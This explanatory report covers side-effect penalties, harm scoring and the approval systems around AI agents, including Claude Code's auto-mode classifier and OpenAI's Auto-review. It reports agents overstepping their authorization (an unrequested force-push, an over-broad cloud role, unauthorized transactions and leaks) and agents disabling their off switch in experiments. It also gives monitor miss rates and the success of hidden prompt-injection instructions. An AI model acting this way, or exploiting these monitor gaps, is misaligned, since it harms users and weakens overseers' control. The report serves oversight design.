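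The company could reduce the number of approval requests by giving standing permission for some irreversible actions, such as short replies without attachments to existing suppliers. To decide which actions qualify, it would have to consider how much damage a wrong message could do.

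## How much harm the action could do

Damage is harder to measure than reversibility because there are so many kinds of it. A programmer can tell a robot not to break vases but can't list everything else in the house that it shouldn't break. AI safety researchers therefore looked for a general measure of how much an agent changes its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed ways to discourage large effects and noted that changes would first need a baseline to be measured against. Researchers then developed two formal measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Practitioners now mostly use simpler scores, but these have some of the same problems.

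### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring how many situations an agent puts out of reach. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder that holds two files, A and B, and deleted files can't be recovered. The folder has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it deletes A, it can reach only two, so it has lost half the states and its penalty is 0.5. If it deletes both files, it has lost three of the four and its penalty is 0.75.

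In words, the penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. In symbols:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the example, R is either 1 or 0, but a designer can make it lower for states that take longer to reach. The agent's score at each step is its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a weight, β, so it deletes a file only if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

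Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. With these methods, deleting one of two files would get the same maximum penalty of 1 as deleting both, so an agent that had already deleted one would have no reason to keep the other.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state equal importance. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The values below are invented.

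| Other goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after deleting A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a report using A** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Free up disk space** | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Schedule a meeting** | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The changes add up to 12. Dividing by the total value after doing nothing, which is 20, gives a scaled penalty of 0.6. In symbols, where Qᵢ is the best value the agent can expect on goal i, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing:

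Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If the weight λ is 0.5 and deleting the file earns a reward of 0.2, the adjusted reward is −0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent leaves the file alone.

The other goals can be random. In one of Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to deter the agent from causing the side effect, probably because damage interferes with many goals at once, including those the designer forgot to mention.

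Freeing up disk space adds to the penalty because Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses. They wanted to penalize agents for resisting correction. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve much more than one that is switched off, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

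### Why the baseline matters

If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, changes that would have happened without the agent also count as its effects, so it may try to prevent them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. An office agent with this baseline might lock a document to stop colleagues from editing it.

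Another option is to compare the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. But an agent judged this way rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, earned a reward for it, and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, although the software must also look ahead to catch delayed effects. The comparison still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wrongly rejecting the rental applicant would likewise appear to change very little, because the flat would also go to someone else if the agent ignored her application.

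### Attempts to use these measures outside grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure compares every pair of states, so they called it "not tractable" for anything more complex than a grid world. A folder of 20 files, each either present or absent, has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment. An agent that emails a supplier, for example, can't see who the supplier forwards the message to.

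Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, went further by testing a side-effect penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. On one task, the penalized agent earned 11% more reward than an agent without a penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. On another task, it caused only a quarter fewer. When the researchers made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving. SafeLife is also still a simulated grid. A review by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising but important challenges unsolved.

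*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the values of other goals with scores from several reviewers. The method still needs a safe baseline action and is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

Other researchers are working on the missing simulator. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a model that predicts how a Word, Excel or PowerPoint screen will look after an action. Its prediction could show that a click will delete a column, but not what happens when a colleague relies on the spreadsheet. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), looking only a few steps ahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while searching deeply takes exponentially more computation.

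A simpler approach is to count actions the user didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of runs on tasks with ambiguous requests. This works in a test because the designers decide in advance what the user authorized. In a live product, when an agent needs to ask, it is often because the request doesn't make clear what the user authorized.

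### Severity, likelihood and blast radius

Practitioners usually estimate how bad a mistake would be, how likely it is, and how many people, systems or records it could affect (its blast radius). *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, combines these three estimates in a formula adapted from the one banks use for loan losses.

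Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee treat reversibility as part of severity, discounting the size of the harm by the chance that someone detects the mistake in time and can remedy it.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of using the wrong rate on an invoice, which would overcharge the customer €50. The company has an 80% chance of noticing in time and, if it does, a 90% chance of correcting the overcharge. The chance of recovery is therefore 72%, which reduces the severity from €50 to €14. The expected harm is €0.14 for one customer and €700 if the agent applies the same rate to 5,000 customers at once.

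The action has a 1% chance of overcharging customers by €250,000 in total before anyone corrects the error, and a small company might not survive that. A manager who saw only the expected loss of €700 might accept the risk without asking for approval.

The formula also handles only one kind of harm at a time. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a sum of money or a breach of regulations. A company that adds these harms into a single score has still chosen an exchange rate, though its staff may not notice. It would be safer to set separate limits, for example on the money an agent can spend and the customer records it can share.

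*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives a formula for blast radius when software repairs an online service. It takes each service that depends on the one being repaired, multiplies its weight (its share of traffic) by the chance that the repair will disrupt it, and adds up the results. If a restart has a 50% chance of disrupting a service with a weight of 0.6 and a 20% chance of disrupting one with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. This is easy to automate, but traffic is a poor guide to importance. A payroll service that staff use once a month would get a low weight even on payday.

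The same tool call can also be much more serious for one target than another. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such differences by changing one risk factor at a time. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the variation. The six factors were the harmfulness of the action itself, the number of people or things affected, their vulnerability, what else depends on them, whether anyone can intervene beforehand, and reversibility.

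Across 20 models, changing the number affected or the oversight led to particularly high rates of unsafe actions. Removing the chance to review an action beforehand made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe, so a company shouldn't rely on the agent to become more careful when nobody is checking. The harness can count recipients and require approval above a limit, regardless of the model's risk assessment.

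### Who bears the harm

An action that affects only one person could harm the user or a stranger, so *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) records who may be affected (the user, a third party, the system's owner or the public) separately from its severity score of 0 to 5. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) includes who is affected in its blast radius score, which is 0 for harm to the user alone, 1 for a team, 2 for all users of a service, and 3 for outside systems or third parties.

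*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) goes further and ranks harm to others above irreversible harm to the user. Its scale, designed for security tests, runs from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). Permanently deleting the user's own files is L3, while a harmful action that reaches another person or shared data is L4, even if it is reversible. This can give strange results, such as ranking an unwanted calendar invitation to another person above the loss of the only copy of the user's thesis. But it corrects for approval rules' tendency to favor the person using the agent.

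Even this scale could miss the harm to the rental applicant. Owiredu-Ashley's software determines whether an action affects someone else partly from details such as an email's recipients. Software that checked only recipients and file ownership would classify changing her status to "rejected" as a reversible action affecting only the landlord. To prevent this error, the developer would have to label the status field as affecting applicants.

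### Twelve action classes for financial services

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts a financial agent's possible actions into twelve classes. A bank would state which classes of action each agent may and may not take.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| **A1: Read** | Query transactions | Not applicable |
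| **A2: Analyse** | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| **A3: Draft for a person** | Draft an email | Fully reversible |
| **A4: Recommend** | Recommend how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
| **A5: Write internally** | Add a case note | Reversible |
| **A6: Commit internally** | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| **A7: Communicate externally** | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| **A8: Make a bounded transaction** | Block a card | Partially reversible |
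| **A9: Move funds** | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| **A10: File with a regulator** | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| **A11: Change access or infrastructure** | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| **A12: Delegate** | Create another agent | Amplifying |

The actions at the top of the list are there because of the further damage they make possible, although Hsu and colleagues call reversibility the organising variable. An administrator can often restore an old permission in seconds, but altering permissions still ranks above moving money because an agent with more access can do more damage before anyone notices. Creating another agent ranks highest for a similar reason.

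The list is less convincing at the bottom, where it counts recommendations as fully reversible. A recommendation can settle the outcome, as the credit score did in the SCHUFA case. If staff usually follow an agent's advice, an agent that can only recommend may need as much supervision as one that decides.

Hsu and colleagues add six modifiers, including the sensitivity of the data, the impact on customers and markets, and how many parties the system affects. These matter for actions such as blocking a card, which is only a nuisance for a customer at home but could leave a traveller unable to pay for a hotel.

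### Five criteria for autonomy

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes rules for AI systems that write, defend and test software. He considers reversibility the most important of five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". The five are:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
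- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come before a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check independent of the agent's model can tell if the action is right.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker could influence the information the agent acts on, or whether the action changes a safeguard.

An agent can act with full autonomy only if the action does well on every criterion except time-criticality, which doesn't matter at this level. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies. If there is time for a proper review, a person must approve any action that has serious consequences or is hard to reverse. For example, someone should approve AI-written code that controls who can log in.

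Some actions can't wait for a person to approve them. If a suspicious address is flooding a website with requests, the site may be down before anyone answers a prompt. Ghanem would let the agent block the address within limits that a person set beforehand, and the block would expire automatically. The agent would not be able to take an action that can neither wait for approval nor fit within such limits.

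Ghanem would limit the agent to giving advice when there is no reliable independent check and either the consequences are serious or an attacker may have influenced the evidence. Approval wouldn't be enough in these cases because the reviewer would have no good way to tell whether the proposal was right.

These criteria handle urgency and deception much better than a reversibility test does. But the organisation's accountable owner decides what counts as a "high" consequence, and for the screening agent that owner could be the landlord. The criteria protect a rental applicant only if the landlord counts her losses as well as the rent at stake.

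### Scoring tool calls one at a time

In its February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic had its Claude model rate each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

Most calls were low-risk. Sending meeting reminders had an average risk score of 1.7, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. A group of calls that hid code for stealing credentials scored 6.0, among the highest of the published examples. Anthropic suspects, however, that many of the riskiest groups were security tests rather than real use.

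The scores are useful for comparing actions but can't serve directly as approval thresholds. Anthropic gave the model no strict criteria for each number, and people disagree about how risky an action is. A group's average can also obscure large differences between the actions in it. Autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged only 2.2, but that group could include both a $10 trade and one that stakes someone's savings.

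The study found that 73% of calls had a human in the loop, but this is an upper bound because the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures don't show whether anyone was watching when the 0.8% of calls that looked irreversible ran.

Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. Coding agents make many calls per task, so a sample of calls over-represents them. The 0.8% figure may therefore not hold for a company whose agent mainly emails customers.

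Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, which makes even the 0.8% hard to interpret. If irreversible calls were independent and equally likely everywhere, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call, so most long sessions would need some protection. If a few email agents made nearly all of the irreversible calls, most sessions would contain none, and it would make sense to concentrate protection on a few products.

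Scoring calls separately also misses harm that builds up. An agent that issues 400 refunds of €20 has paid out €8,000, although no single refund would worry anyone. Calls can also combine across agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, together doing something none of them could do alone.

A model may fail to recognize escalation even when it sees the whole sequence of actions. Owiredu-Ashley asked three AI models to grade complete records of agent runs. Their grades agreed closely with each other and with those of his rule-based software, but all three models graded every chain of escalating actions as L4, the grade for a single harmful action, instead of L6.

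When the harm from separate actions simply adds up, a running total is more reliable than a model's judgment. A shop could let its agent issue €20 refunds without asking, but require approval once the day's refunds reach €500.

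## How AI companies and public guidance set approval points

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that act faster than a user can follow, so both have had to turn these criteria into rules. The rules depend on how severe an action's effects are, whether it can be reversed, and whether the user has already asked for it. OpenAI started with a policy on which actions its agents had to confirm with the user. Anthropic's coding agent at first asked users to approve most actions that changed anything, and the company later handed most of those approvals to a second AI model.

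### OpenAI's policy for Operator

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published at the same time, explains how the company decided when the agent should stop. Staff looked separately at tasks, which are what users want done, and at the actions needed to do them. Buying shoes is a task, while searching for a pair and paying for it are actions. Staff then chose among four kinds of treatment for each task or action, based on how much harm it could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome.

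| Treatment | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Searching for shoes | Nothing |
| **Confirmed** | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Approve the action just before it happens |
| **Supervised** | Working in an email account | Keep watching, because the agent pauses if the user leaves |
| **Refused** | Trading stocks, making bank transactions | Do it without the agent |

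Supervision, which OpenAI calls "watch mode", makes sense when an agent could do harm at any of dozens of steps. An agent working through someone's inbox might reveal private information in a reply, a search or a form, so there may be no single point at which to ask for approval.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 harmful mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Reversibility wasn't enough, since a user could correct the reminder in seconds but might already have missed a dose. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

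OpenAI also tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't count false alarms, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. The confirmation requests came from the model, which OpenAI had trained to ask, rather than from a checkpoint in the harness.

### Confirmation scores since 2025

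Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, did about as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports an overall confirmation recall of 91.0%, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many confirmations as failures. Recall was higher for three critical kinds of action: 100.0% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document), and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Most of the misses were therefore probably in actions where a mistake would matter less.

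One of the agent's refusal rules protected people other than the user. The agent was supposed to refuse to make high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, and it refused in all ten of OpenAI's manual tests. Ten tests are very few. The rule also depends on what counts as highly sensitive, so it might not stop an AI agent used by a landlord from rejecting an applicant over an eviction record in a public court file.

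The scores have barely changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% for financial transactions, 99% for high-stakes communication and 93% for confirmations in general. The older GPT-5.2 scored 100%, 100% and 94% on the same tests. If the 98% held in everyday use, one in 50 payments that needed confirmation would go through without it. A shop might tolerate that for office supplies but not for transfers to new suppliers, where it would need a check that doesn't depend on the model.

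OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by measuring what went wrong instead of how often the agent asked for approval. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put agents in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be done safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without its confirmation policy, which is written instructions about when to get the user's approval.

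| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any** | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| **Unauthorized transaction** | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| **Data leak** | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| **Unauthorized message to an outsider** | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved bad outcomes for Sol, the older model, but made little difference for Astra, the newer one, except in transactions. Astra without the policy also did better overall than Sol with it. Upgrading the model may therefore improve safety more than writing better approval instructions, although even Astra made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

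Counting bad outcomes is better than counting confirmations, because a confirmation is only useful if it prevents a bad outcome. But the results don't include how often each model interrupted the user. If Astra asked twice as many questions with the policy as without it, the drop in bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0% might not have been worth the extra interruptions.

### OpenAI's current rules for developers

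OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate browsers and desktops, gave more detailed rules in its mid-2026 version.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| **The user must take over** | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning |
| **Always confirm just before acting** | Deleting data, changing who has access, sending a message as the user, making a payment, installing downloaded software, taking medical-care actions |
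| **Permission in the original request can be enough** | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, sending specific sensitive data the user agreed to share |

The difference between the last two levels matters most for authorization. If a user writes "delete last year's invoices", the agent still has to ask again after selecting the files, because the user hasn't seen which ones it will delete. If the user writes "upload my CV to this job site", the agent can go ahead without asking again.

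The levels don't closely follow how reversible an action is. Unsubscribing from notifications always needs confirmation, although the user can usually subscribe again in a moment. An upload can go ahead on earlier permission, although disclosure can't be undone. Uploading without asking again is reasonable when the request names both the file and the recipient, because the user would learn nothing new from a second question.

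Under these rules, only the user's own instructions count as permission. The agent has to treat an email that reads "Approved, please pay today" as information from a third party, even if the user forwarded it. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so the agent has to ask before filling in the form rather than before submitting it. In other cases, OpenAI advises the agent to do all the safe work it can and ask just before the risky step, when the user has something definite to review. The agent can ask the user to confirm several risky actions at once if they are all imminent and well defined.

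Developers can change much of this. OpenAI trains its models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can configure. By November 2026 the company had shortened the main guide and moved the specific approval requirements to a separate page. In the main guide, OpenAI now advises keeping users in charge of purchases, sending data, and anything destructive or hard to undo.

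### The three tiers of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for approval much more often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, records that it required permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, itself an AI model, decides most of these approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers into which actions are sorted.

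Actions in Tier 1 run immediately. They include reading and searching files, and anything the user has allowed with a standing rule. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command. Many users had set up such rules for convenience, and keeping them would have let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them.

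Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, because programmers keep their projects under version control and can review the changes later. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, describes the same arrangement in October. This arrangement works well for ordinary source code but less well for a file that another program runs automatically, since restoring the old version of a script doesn't reverse what the script has already done.

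Everything else is in Tier 3 and goes to the classifier. This includes most commands, visits to web pages, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

### Block rules and exceptions

The classifier works from more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage
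- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting things without good reason, for example by running code from an unfamiliar source or searching for passwords that might work
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a live service or a job that the agent didn't create

These groups combine several of the earlier tests. The first concerns irreversible loss and disclosure. The second, like the top of Hsu and colleagues' list for financial agents, concerns actions that make later damage more likely. The fourth depends on who owns what the agent is changing, so deleting a colleague's computing job is more serious than deleting one the agent started. The "other people" in this group are mainly colleagues who share a computer system. No group covers decisions about people, such as tenants or job applicants. That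 is understandable in a tool for programmers, but it makes the rules a poor model for a landlord's agent.

Exceptions allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise stop. For example, the agent may install packages that the project already lists as requirements, and upload its work to the branch it is using, which is its own working copy of the code. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in. A company can add its own servers and storage to the trusted list and edit the block rules and exceptions.

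For each action, the classifier checks the block rules, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorized it. It is supposed to judge the action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script, so the agent can't hide a deletion behind a harmless-looking command.

### Why the second stage lowers false alarms and raises misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

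| | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocks and can release them, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. In a session with 250 harmless actions that matched Anthropic's sample, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 21, while the full system would wrongly block about one.

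A false alarm here is also less disruptive than an unnecessary approval prompt. The classifier blocks the action and returns a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. The user gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running in an automated job with no user to ask, the program stops instead.

The 52 overeager actions are the most realistic test of misses. They come from Anthropic employees' own sessions, where the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. But the 17% miss rate represents only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company also found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

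Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read every prompt.

### Whether the user's words cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes waiting for review). The agent then tried a force-push, which overwrites the saved history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

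A request usually gives the agent a goal and leaves the method open. Anthropic therefore tells auto mode's classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The classifier is also told to treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In a case from the company's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but auto mode is meant to block this action because the agent guessed which job to cancel, and that job might have belonged to someone else.

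Taken literally, that instruction would make the classifier stop nearly every action, since an agent chooses almost every step itself. The classifier therefore has to identify which choices the user would obviously accept. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent the misses, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

It also tried hiding the user's messages from the classifier, leaving only the agent's tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore let the classifier approve risky actions the user wants, but they also lead it to approve some the user doesn't want.

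Anthropic chose a version of the classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Otherwise the agent could argue that the user had "implicitly approved" something, or a web page could contain text that appeared to give permission. But without that information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

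An agent can delegate part of its work to a second agent, which receives its instructions in the same form as a user's request. A classifier watching only the second agent would treat all of those instructions as coming from a person. Auto mode therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent sends them, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich independently tested how Claude Code's auto mode handles unclear permission. They took four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the request for each. The 128 requests differed in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the situation was. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human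 Review?* reports that auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. That figure includes edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% don't contradict each other. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests. A Claude model, with some human checking, labeled which actions the user had authorized, and people could reasonably disagree with some of those labels. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, so a team whose members write things like "tidy up the server" should expect a miss rate above 17%.

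OpenAI has found a similar weakness. Its "dots", launched in September 2026, are agents that work continuously for a user, often on one task after another. In OpenAI's tests, dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases where a permission changed explicitly partway through a task. They did worse when they had to infer from records and context that a permission no longer applied. With five other tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, compared with 19.7% with ten. None of the oversteps was severe. A longer sequence offers more chances to overstep, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the agent's judgment got worse.

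*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability on its own by presenting each of 40 scenarios with four different authorization contexts. A reviewer that judged only how dangerous the operation looked would give the same answer in all four.

### Auto mode becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with several tests, including a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands and a comparison of how much harm occurred in real sessions. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a downloaded project can't switch off the checks through its own settings. If it includes a setting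 to do so, the session starts in manual mode.

The most important change to the rules added a category of "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. The classifier no longer has to work out what the user meant when it evaluates these actions. By default, the category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a company can add other actions. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. OpenAI's rule that an agent must always confirm a deletion also avoids guessing what the user meant, because the agent asks again. This is less restrictive, but it relies on the user to read the question.

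Two other updates give the classifier information it used to lack. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before code leaves the computer, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. It also receives information about which unsaved changes are at risk before a command that could discard them runs.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and shared some of them to help Anthropic improve it. Apollo then tested the improved version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The announcement doesn't include a new figure for the real overeager actions, which were the source of the 17% figure.

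In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the auto mode result.

At Anthropic, auto mode has also caught authorization mistakes. When a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. The classifier flagged the role as far broader than the request. This was probably an easier case than "clean up the PR", because the user had stated the limit.

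Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and cuts off the network. A second agent reviews an action only if Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox.

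In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Claude Code's classifier would check many of the commands that Codex runs without review. A sandbox gives stronger protection against leaks, because the operating system can block a network connection whatever the agent intends. But it doesn't prevent damage to files the agent is allowed to change. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could misbehave inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

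Auto-review, like auto mode, considers the user's intentions and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. It missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, compared with 17% for auto mode in Anthropic's. These figures don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic examples and Anthropic used real ones. When OpenAI later adapted Auto-review for dots, the reviewer was somewhat weaker when authorization was ambiguous than in other cases.

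The Trajectory Labs test compared the two products directly. Hidden instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer prevented many more attacks than Anthropic's in this test, mainly because the model it protected was more vulnerable to them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

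### Singapore's framework and other official guidance

Governments have mostly left such details to companies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. One of the framework's main recommendations is that organisations decide in advance when a person must approve an agent's actions. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything that users have chosen to approve themselves.

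OpenAI also used high stakes and irreversibility as criteria for Operator. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because software can detect it without estimating harm. If an agent that has only ever read sales figures opens the payroll database, the harness can ask for approval even if nobody wrote a rule about payroll. The criterion doesn't help when the harmful behaviour is routine. If a screening agent matches applicants to eviction records by name alone every day, it isn't behaving unusually when it rejects the wrong person.

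Singapore's guidance is closer to a working approval rule than the US memorandum M-25-21 or Canada's directive, since neither of those classifies an agent's individual actions. But Canada's directive is stricter about who decides, because it requires a human decision at Levels III and IV. A federal department couldn't hand approvals at those levels to a classifier, however few mistakes it made.

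## The tests applied to ten agent actions

The table below applies five tests to ten agent actions. The tests are Article 22 of the GDPR, the Colorado act, California's rules, Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes, and a simple test of severity.

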